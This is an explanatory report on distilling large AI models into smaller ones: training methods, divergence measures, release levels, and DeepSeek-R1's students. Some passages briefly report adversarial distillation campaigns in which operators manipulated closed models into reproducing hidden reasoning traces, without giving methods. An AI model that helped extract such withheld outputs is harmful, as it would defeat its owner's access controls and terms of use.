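# Distilling frontier AI models into smaller ones, and the case for withholding release

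## Distillation, release and the claim that links them

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on another's outputs: its answers, the probabilities behind them, or its judgements of other answers. The model being trained is called the student, and the other is the teacher. Developers mostly distil their own large models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models and sells them as a fast, cheap option. Outsiders can also distil a model, using whatever access they have to it, so developers have reason to consider distillation when deciding who may use a new model.

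### How developers make a language model

A large language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a digit. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. Gemma 3, a family of small models from Google, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes. Toner puts the weights of today's leading models at several terabytes. Anyone who has a model's weights can run, study and retrain it.

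Training sets the model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. Google DeepMind used 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter run of the same kind on selected text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

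Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to generate many failed attempts for each useful one. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now devote more than half of their computing resources to it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer with a good teacher model can skip part of this trial and error by training its student on solutions the teacher has already found.

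Developers can use distillation at more than one stage of training. Google DeepMind used it in both the pre-training and the later training of Gemma 3, but still had to process trillions of tokens and finish with reinforcement learning. A "distilled" model is therefore seldom made by distillation alone. Toner describes distillation as one part of a larger training pipeline, and says it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases.

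### What each degree of release gives an outsider

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest any developer has reached at the time. Most people use one without handling its weights, through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model on the owner's servers and receive the reply. Several degrees of release lie between total secrecy and a public download, and they differ in how much material for training models they give others.

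A developer can keep a finished model for internal use only. Anthropic and OpenAI often do this with their most capable models for months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Outsiders then can't train on the model's outputs. They may still benefit indirectly if the developer distils the model and sells access to the student, because the student's outputs are shaped by the hidden teacher.

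The next step is access for vetted customers. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026, it judged that the model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first to do so under the company's own framework. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testers could in principle train another model on the outputs they see, but the owner knows who they are and can watch their few accounts closely.

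The general version of Astra is an example of public access with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can obtain. Axios reports that if those safeguards flag an action, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, and a task running through the API stops. Public access is enough for distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that users normally see the final response, a summary of the model's reasoning, and its interactions with tools. The full reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates while working towards an answer, is hidden because it can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes it especially good training data.

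Hiding the trace protects some kinds of work better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, nearly everything worth learning is in the hidden trace. ChinaTalk points out that in programming, the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the whole sequence of actions remains visible. Customers can also ask a model to grade other answers and explain its criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists as a way to extract capability. The Forum, an industry body, calls covert training of this kind "adversarial distillation", and it often breaks the model owner's terms of use.

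Anyone can download a model with open weights, such as Gemma 3. They can then run it without an account or a usage limit, see the probability of every possible next token, and record the activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network. An API customer usually gets only the chosen token. The owner of a closed model can therefore distil from much richer data than its competitors can.

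### The previous level

People often claim that distillation can bring a student model up to "the previous level". This level can be defined as the capability of the best model from the generation before the current one, measured over a broad set of tests, but it is still hard to determine precisely.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a generation. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 about two weeks later. The level before o3 could be that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or that of o1, OpenAI's own earlier model. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 overlap, so we can't tell from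 the index with much confidence which was better.

A single score also hides a model's profile. Google DeepMind describes its distilled 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a flagship of Google's previous generation. The company's own test results, in per cent, give a more mixed picture:

| Test | Subject | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
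| MATH | Competition mathematics | 55.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| HiddenMath | Mathematics | 14.8 | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20.4 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 56.9 | 67.5 | 75.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 34.3 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 9.2 | 10.0 | 24.9 |

The small model beats the old flagship in mathematics but answers fewer than half as many factual recall questions correctly. Google DeepMind does not name Gemma's teacher, so the earlier model in the table may not be the one that taught it. The comparison with Gemma 2, a model of about the same size, is perhaps more informative, because a year's improvement in training raised the MATH score by 33 points but the SimpleQA score by less than one.

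Size is part of the explanation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on earlier work which found that a model can store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, though some estimates run to 3.6. At two bits, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold less than seven gigabytes of facts, however good its teacher. Reasoning has no such fixed limit, and better training can fit more of it into the same number of parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a matching pattern across 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with factual recall rising by a roughly constant amount each time the parameter count doubles. But the Gemma models in that comparison fall below the trend and the Llama models above it, which suggests that differences in data or training also matter.

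The distillation method also matters. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested a common method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies a correction at each token. The student's score on recent competition mathematics rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, about a quarter of the way to its teacher's 43.8%. On questions about events of 2026, its score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although the teacher for that subject scored 84.6%. Teachers and students were the same size, so limited capacity cannot explain these results. In a separate test with artificial facts, a different training objective raised the same base model's recall from 11% to 54%, so the failure on facts was largely due to the choice of objective.

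The effect of distillation also depends on when in training it happens. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that moderate distillation during pre-training tended to improve both reasoning and recall in a one-billion-parameter student. During mid-training it still helped reasoning, but the student learned facts more slowly than it would have from ordinary text. These are small models, and the size of the effect may well differ for frontier models.

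A claim that a student model has reached the previous level is therefore incomplete without the names of the tests used. How much a shortfall in factual knowledge matters depends on the use. It may hardly affect a programming assistant that can search documentation, but it will affect a model that has to answer from memory.

### Other routes to the same capability

Distilling a model is different from copying it, even when the student resembles its teacher. Someone who steals a weights file has the original model at its full capability, without the months of research and the money that went into training it. Distillation produces a new set of weights, which the follower (a developer whose best model is behind the frontier) must train with its own staff and computers. Toner therefore tells the Senate committee that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. From outside, distillation can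 still look similar to intrusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, and adds that they broke no encryption and compromised no database.

Followers also learn methods, which doesn't require a teacher's outputs. They may read about a technique in a paper or hire a researcher who knows it, and Toner notes that a valuable secret of this sort can fit into a single sentence. Followers can also make progress without any one secret, because methods improve across the field. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If that rate held for two years, reaching the same capability would take roughly a thirty-sixth of the original compute, with or without a teacher.

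ChinaTalk uses "drafting", the cycling term for saving effort by riding behind someone else, to describe the ways followers benefit from a leader's work, such as distillation, proven methods, theft, and training data and practice tasks that can be bought more cheaply once they are a few months old. Keeping a model from the public cuts off the outputs used for distillation but leaves most of the other routes open.

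Two further techniques make an existing model smaller. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. Google DeepMind's quantised version of the largest Gemma 3 takes up about 14 gigabytes instead of 54. Both techniques start from the weights, so an outsider with only API access cannot use them. Developers also combine these methods with distillation. For example, Google DeepMind trained its quantised Gemma models for about 5,000 further steps with the full model's probabilities as the target.

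Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. Distillation probably contributed to this trend, but better methods and plain compression could have too, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

### From compression to dispute

Distillation began as a way to save computing power. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his colleagues showed that a small classification model could learn from the labels a larger one assigned and keep much of its knowledge, according to the technology publication Techzine. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, developed the idea for image and speech recognition in 2015 and named it distillation. DistilBERT, a well-known distilled language model from 2019, was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its performance.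 In October 2024 OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its API, and provided instructions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose behaviour closely resembled that of OpenAI's o1, and a dispute began over whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published accounts of what they called distillation attacks.

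Each release of a stronger model gives trailing developers a better teacher to distill from, so its developer may have a reason to delay the release or limit who can use the model.

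## How a smaller model is trained from a larger one

How useful a released model is as a teacher depends on which of its outputs other developers can get. Some distillation methods need the probabilities the teacher computes for each token, while others need only the text it generates. A model's owner can use all of these methods and often combines several in one training run.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

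In ordinary pre-training, the only correct answer at each position is the token that came next in the text. A teacher model can instead supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) calls these probabilities soft targets and argues that even the small ones carry information. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW very little chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times more than its chance of being a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities can learn that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables, which the label "BMW" alone would not teach it.

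In one test, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the images they used to train a student to recognise handwritten digits. The student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. After the researchers corrected its bias against 3s, the student recognised 98.6% of those in the test. They chose the size of the correction using the same test, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

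For a language model, the teacher and student both process the same text, and each produces a probability distribution at every position. The training software measures how far apart the two distributions are and adjusts only the student's weights to bring them closer.

The probabilities come from raw scores, or logits, which the softmax function converts:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for token i, qᵢ is its probability, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so token C has nearly three times its earlier weight in the student's training target. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both teacher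 and student during training, then set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

The best temperature depends on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each layer of the digit recogniser, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better if it ignores the teacher's least likely answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) instead sharpens the teacher's distribution with a temperature of 0.5, which would turn the three probabilities above into roughly 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005.

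#### Two ways to measure the difference

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the teacher's distribution and Q for the student's, it comes in two directions:

Forward: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Reverse: D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the student currently gives the three tokens 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20:

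| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.236 | −0.168 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.046 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 | +0.277 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.121 | 0.164 |

The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the reverse divergence weights it by the student's. The largest term in the forward divergence is for token A, to which the teacher assigns a high probability and the student a lower one. The largest term in the reverse divergence is for token C, to which the student assigns four times the teacher's probability.

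The difference matters most when a student is too small to match its teacher everywhere. Suppose a student assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the 0.98 on token A. Its forward divergence is 0.650 nats, because it has almost dropped token B, which the teacher would produce a quarter of the time. Its reverse divergence is 0.281 nats. Training on the forward divergence therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, even if some of its probability ends up on poor answers, while training on the reverse lets it concentrate its probability on one of the teacher's common answers and give little to the others.

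Google DeepMind trained two of its Gemma 2 models on a teacher's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), according to *Gemma 2* (2024). Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that the cross-entropy equals the forward divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence.

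This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the developer chooses. It also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise the two lists of probabilities don't line up. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* paired Llama 3.1 teachers with Llama 3.2 students for this reason. Lambert thinks the need for a shared tokenizer partly explains why the technique thrives inside a single company's family of models.

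### Training on the teacher's text

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, and use supervised fine-tuning to train the student to reproduce the answers. This is what most people now mean by one company distilling another's model. The student's loss is the sum of −ln Q over the tokens of each answer, the same as if a person had written the answer.

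Training on the teacher's text gives the student the same information, but with more noise. If the teacher samples its tokens from the distribution above, token A will appear in about 70% of samples, B in 25% and C in 5%. The student's loss, averaged over many samples, is then the same cross-entropy that Google DeepMind computed directly. Each sample shows only one token, so a student usually needs more examples to learn as much.

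The datasets have grown accordingly. Lambert puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Much of the increase in tokens comes from longer examples, since a reasoning trace can be many times the length of the answer it leads to.

Developers filter the answers before training, because fine-tuning also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. They can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. When preparing data for Gemma 2, Google DeepMind also removed duplicates, personal information, unsafe answers and answers in which the model misidentified itself.

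If a developer can recognise correct answers, it can filter the training data to be better than the teacher's typical work. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. If eight attempts were independent, at least one would be correct about 98% of the time, and the developer could keep only that one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a teacher that fails a problem once will often fail it again, but filtering can still produce a fairly reliable set of examples from an unreliable teacher.

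Fine-tuning a smaller model on a larger model's answers requires only the text of those answers. Lambert notes that when closed services began to hide their full reasoning traces, developers turned to open-weight teachers more often and tried harder to trick closed models into outputting the hidden text.

The method has a weakness even when the traces are available. During training, the student always continues text that a stronger model wrote, but in use it continues its own, and one poor step can lead to a situation that no example covered. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Lambert compares it to a result from robotics and other imitation learning. If a learner errs at a small rate ε on situations its teacher would meet, its total loss over L steps can grow with εL². Training on situations the learner itself creates lowers the bound to εL under suitable conditions, so doubling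 the length of a task doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. Lambert presents this as an analogy, because a language model's token is seldom simply right or wrong.

### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by having the student write the training text and the teacher score it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* distinguishes it from ordinary distillation solely by which model generates that text. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training step at the Chinese company Xiaomi. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the student writes a complete answer to each. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given to every token in each answer, and the software adjusts the student to reduce the reverse divergence.

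In the three-token example, the student learns from a score for each token it picks. If it picks A, the score is ln(0.70/0.50), or +0.34, and training makes A more likely. If it picks C, the score is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, and training makes C less likely. Token B gets a mild −0.18. Weighted by how often the student picks each token, the scores average −0.164, the negative of the reverse divergence.

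Reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole answer, which provides little information about where a failed attempt went wrong. Here the student gets a score at each token. Ma and colleagues found that about 25,000 to 30,000 examples per subject were enough for the student to match its teacher at following instructions and at software engineering. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. However, the smaller figure doesn't include the reinforcement learning each teacher had already gone through.

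The score for a single chosen token takes little compute but is noisy. Ma and colleagues also describe a version that uses the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that single-token estimates often made training unstable, so DeepSeek compared teacher and student over the whole vocabulary when it trained its V4 models. That meant handling about 128,000 probabilities per position for each teacher. To avoid storing them, DeepSeek kept the values from the teacher's last layer, which are 7,168 numbers per position for a teacher with V4-Pro's dimensions, and recomputed the probabilities when it needed them.

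All these versions need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) explicitly assumes access to these probabilities and a vocabulary shared by teacher and student. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) also trains the student on some of the teacher's activations, which normally only someone with the weights can record.

The teacher's preference is not always the best guide, because it may favour a step that leads to a solution only if a stronger model carries out the rest. *When to Follow the Teacher* therefore uses a quantity called the advantage, which compares the student's expected reward after a given token with its expected reward when it makes its usual choices.

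The method is also poor at teaching the student new facts. In Tang and Yang's artificial tests of a skill, the share of the student's attempts that were exactly right rose from near zero to above 95% during training, and the divergence fell towards zero. In their tests of facts, the share never passed about 30%, and the divergence stopped falling. The remaining divergence was mostly at the digits that depended on a fact the student hadn't learned, where the teacher gave one digit a high probability and the student spread its probability over several. A likely reason is that the student seldom produced the correct digits, so training had few chances to reinforce them.

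### Combining several teachers

Much of the 2026 work uses on-policy distillation to combine models rather than to shrink one. When a developer trains a single model on mathematics, programming and web search at once, progress in one subject often damages performance in another. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues first fine-tune a general model, then make several copies of it and train each on one subject with reinforcement learning. Finally, they train the original general model on-policy, sending each of its answers to the specialist copy for that subject.

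One test on a model with 30 billion parameters used a scale where 0 is the general model's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level. On-policy distillation scored 0.94, mixed reinforcement learning 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' text 0.82. Fine-tuning did about as well as the specialists at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where the model has to take many steps in a row. That fits the exposure bias explanation, though a single comparison can't confirm it.

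Xiaomi used the same process for MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. But in the company's own results, the student matched or beat its best teacher on only eight of twelve tests. On BrowseComp, a test of web search, it closed less than a third of the gap to that teacher.

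Imitation alone does little to make a student surpass its teachers, so Xiaomi added a reward for the outcome. The training signal at each token becomes ln(P/Q) + αR, where R reflects whether the whole answer succeeded compared with other attempts, and α sets the weight of R. Xiaomi kept this term in MiMo-V2.5, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains it as a way to let the student exceed the limits of any single teacher. The teachers for that model could include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

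DeepSeek relied most heavily on this technique. For V4, it entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. Reinforcement learning remained important, because DeepSeek had used it to train the specialist teachers.

These systems differ from the usual pairing of a large teacher with a small student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) treats distillation from a stronger model to a weaker one as a separate branch of the field. In Ma and colleagues' method, every teacher starts as a copy of the student's checkpoint, so teacher and student are the same size and already write in similar ways. They found that this common origin was critical for stable training. The specialists' success is therefore weak evidence about how well the method would work with an unrelated teacher, such as a competitor's model.

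### Grading answers and writing tasks

A teacher can also grade the student's work instead of providing examples to imitate. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt against written criteria, and the score is used for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi used a strong language model to judge how helpful and safe its model's answers were, giving the judge detailed rubrics and reference answers. It also checked answers with a program where possible.

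Low cost is a major reason to use a model to judge answers. Lambert estimates that one human judgement of which answer is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. He also cites research showing that models grade inconsistently and favour their own writing. A student model trained on such a grader's judgements can learn its preferences along with its standards.

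The grader does not have to be a stronger model. DeepSeek trained V4 to answer and, at the same time, to grade its own attempts using rubrics. By contrast, the model that scored Gemma 2's answers during reinforcement learning was about ten times Gemma 2's size.

Models can write practice problems too. Xiaomi trained its agents (models that act through tools over many steps) on about 320,000 tasks, about 230,000 of which used synthetic prompts. To write a hard search question, its software started with one person, place or thing and followed a chain of related facts. It then obscured some of the details so that the model had to work back along the chain. Grading was easy because the answer was known from the start.

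For checkable tasks like these, the correct answer comes from how the task was built or from running a program, and the student may find solutions that the task's author could not. The teacher contributes a well-chosen set of problems, but the student still has to do the trial and error itself, which takes a lot of compute.

Grading and task-writing need only text, so an outsider can get both from a closed model without seeing a single probability.

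### What the owner has and an outsider lacks

A closed model's customer normally has a narrower choice of methods than its owner:

| Method | What it needs from the teacher | What a closed model's customer normally gets |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities over a shared vocabulary | The chosen token only |
| Fine-tuning on text | Answers, ideally with reasoning traces | Answers, without the full trace |
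| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's own text | No such scores |
| Grading and task-writing | Judgements and problems in writing | Both, within the limits on its account |

A customer can't easily recover the missing probabilities by repeating a request. If a customer sampled the same next token 100 times in the example above, the standard error on token C's probability of 0.05 would be about 0.02, so the customer would know only that the probability was small. That would be a rough estimate for one position in an answer that may contain thousands. The owner can compute exact values for every position each time the model processes the text.

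A customer can imitate on-policy distillation by having the student write an answer and asking the teacher to find the mistakes. The student still learns from its own attempts, but it gets a few sentences of feedback instead of a score for every token. The teacher's owner also pays only what it costs to run the model, not the price charged to customers, and doesn't risk having its account closed. Outsiders with an open-weight teacher have almost the same advantages as its owner, although their student may use a different tokenizer from the teacher's.

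### A model that is too expensive to sell

The owner of a large model can profit from it even if few customers would ever use it, because the owner has the access needed to train a smaller model from it. Hinton and colleagues made the basic case in 2015, when they compared AI systems with insects that have one body for feeding and another for travelling and breeding. Training can take a long time to extract patterns from a vast amount of data, while a product has to answer many people quickly and cheaply, so there is no reason why one model should be best at both.

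A smaller model can take much less computation to run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion, so V4-Pro needs nearly four times as much computation per token, if computation grows in proportion to the parameters used. These two models are not an example of a large model teaching a small one, because DeepSeek pre-trained each on 32 to 33 trillion tokens and the distillation it describes merges specialist models.

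A teacher's owner can recover the cost of generating training data by serving customers from the student instead. Suppose the teacher costs ten times as much per token as the student and writes 10 billion tokens of training data, roughly the size of OpenThoughts 3. Each token served from the student then saves nine tenths of what the teacher would have cost. These savings cover the cost of the data after about 11 billion tokens, not counting the cost of training the student, and they continue for as long as the product sells. The same data can also train more than one student.

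Developing the teacher costs much more, and whether the developer can recover that cost through the students depends on how much better they are than small models trained without a teacher. Google DeepMind's test for Gemma 2 gives some idea of the benefit. A 2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks after distillation from a larger model, compared with 60.3 after ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

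### What developers have disclosed

*Gemma 2* gives an unusually clear early account of distillation. Google DeepMind trained the 27-billion-parameter version from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It trained the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions on a teacher model's probabilities, using 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. These smaller models were trained on more than 50 times the amount of text that would, in theory, make the best use of a training budget. Google DeepMind reasoned that small models were gaining little from more text and needed more information from each token. In later training, a larger model wrote most of the example answers, and a teacher also scored text the students had written. The company had also used distillation in Gemini 1.5.

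When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it released a student model without its teacher. It said it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training.

In the newest detailed disclosures, from 2026, Xiaomi and DeepSeek describe specialist models that exist mainly to train the final model. Xiaomi also describes repeating the process, with the finished student as the starting point for specialised reinforcement learning that produces stronger teachers. Cursor, which makes programming software, has used a model as its own teacher. According to Lambert, when Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the open-weight Kimi K2.5, a judge looked for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to write without the hint what it would have written with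 it. This method is useful to frontier developers, who have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

### Large models as makers of training data

In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a broader argument for this use of large models. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he wrote that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He argued that models were so large because training made them memorise the internet, where examples of good thinking are mixed with a huge amount of incidental detail. A large model could help rewrite that material into a cleaner form, and a model trained on the result could help improve the material again.

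Karpathy called this a staircase and imagined it ending in a perfect training set. He predicted that even a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, would seem very capable by 2024 standards if trained on that set, though it might forget some chemistry. That caveat is consistent with the later finding that distillation transfers reasoning more easily than facts. It is not yet known how far this process can go.

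In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen applied a similar idea to OpenAI's o1, arguing that much of the point of such a model was to create training data for its successor. A reasoning model can spend a long time searching for an answer. When it succeeds, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model needs less searching to reach the answer and can put the saved effort into harder problems. Gwern compared this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose network learned from extensive search until it could play well with very little search.

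On this view, the computers that serve a model to customers would be better used to train the next one. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a version of o1 that used more computation for each answer, instead of keeping it private and using the computation to train o3. If a stronger and cheaper model will soon follow, the company loses little by waiting, and outsiders may never see the models in between.

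The argument depends on recognising a good answer. A program can check a number or run a test, but a proof written in English, a summary of a book or an economic analysis is much harder to check. If the only judge is another model, the next generation may learn that model's mistakes. Gwern was also reasoning from outside OpenAI. The cycle Xiaomi describes resembles the one he had in mind, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained o3, or that OpenAI held a model back for this purpose.

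Gwern's most specific example is also his most doubtful. He claimed that Anthropic had finished a new Claude Opus, its largest type of model, and kept it private to distil it into the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He meant the October 2024 update, which users often called Claude 3.6. Later in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected rumours of this kind in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, stating that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in any way in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

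Amodei said Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his denial. That fits the original June 2024 version better than the October update, so his denial may not cover the exact model Gwern meant. But Gwern gave no direct evidence for his account, and Amodei was in a position to know, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet should not count as a known case of a company withholding a large model to train a smaller one.

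## How much capability the smaller model takes over

Outsiders can't measure how much of a teacher model's capability a student took over if they have no access to the teacher. DeepSeek let outsiders compare R1 with its students by releasing the weights of R1 and of six smaller models it had trained on R1's output.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

To make the students, DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and self-corrections, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). It filtered the solutions for correctness and readability, then used them to fine-tune existing open models with supervised learning, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

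Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares the Qwen students with R1 on MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME, which is a harder test of competition mathematics than MATH. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
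| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the largest Qwen student needs almost as much computation per token as its teacher. However, the student has only about a twentieth as many parameters in which to store knowledge.

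GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing every answer would score about 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that. The students, from largest to smallest, keep 80%, 73%, 52% and 19% of that margin. Going from 32 billion parameters to 14 billion lowers the score by only three points, but going from 14 billion to 7 billion lowers it by another ten.

The students lose far less on MATH, mainly because most of the problems are too easy to separate the models. R1 solves nearly all of them, and a much weaker model can solve most of them too. The 7-billion-parameter student is 4.5 points behind R1 on MATH but 24.3 points behind on AIME, which also tests mathematics. Even on MATH, the student gets 7.2% of the problems wrong, well over twice R1's 2.7%.

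Limited knowledge may be part of the explanation, along with difficulty. GPQA questions often require facts from physics, chemistry or biology as well as a chain of reasoning, and a small model can store fewer facts. At all four sizes, the students keep a larger share of R1's AIME score than of its margin over guessing on GPQA. A shortage of knowledge as well as skill would produce this result, but three tests are too few to confirm that as the cause.

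The comparison also omits the Qwen models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much they gained from it. Nor does it test plain factual recall. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) more broadly criticizes headline results for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 for not separating the effects of model size, training budget and the computation a model spends on each answer. R1's students learned to write long solutions, and some of their success may come from that extra writing.

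Sources disagree about how DeepSeek trained the student models. Epoch AI says in a footnote that they learned from R1's token probabilities, while TheSequence describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. Text is more likely, since R1 and the Qwen models don't share a tokenizer. If so, a follower could do the same with comparable solutions from a closed model.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI considered how much computing power distillation could save a developer with a tenth of a leading company's compute. It required the student model to keep around 95% of the original model's benchmark performance across a broad range of subjects, a fairly demanding condition. It concluded that distillation could probably cut the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold, and called this a weak guess based on patchy evidence.

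Part of that evidence comes from the R1 students. Epoch AI found that they needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores and multiple orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. It was suspicious of such a large difference and took it as a reason not to estimate a general saving from either test. Whether a student meets the 95% condition also depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student meets it on MATH, where the threshold is 92.4%, but even the 32-billion-parameter student misses it on AIME and GPQA, where the thresholds are 75.8% and 67.9%.

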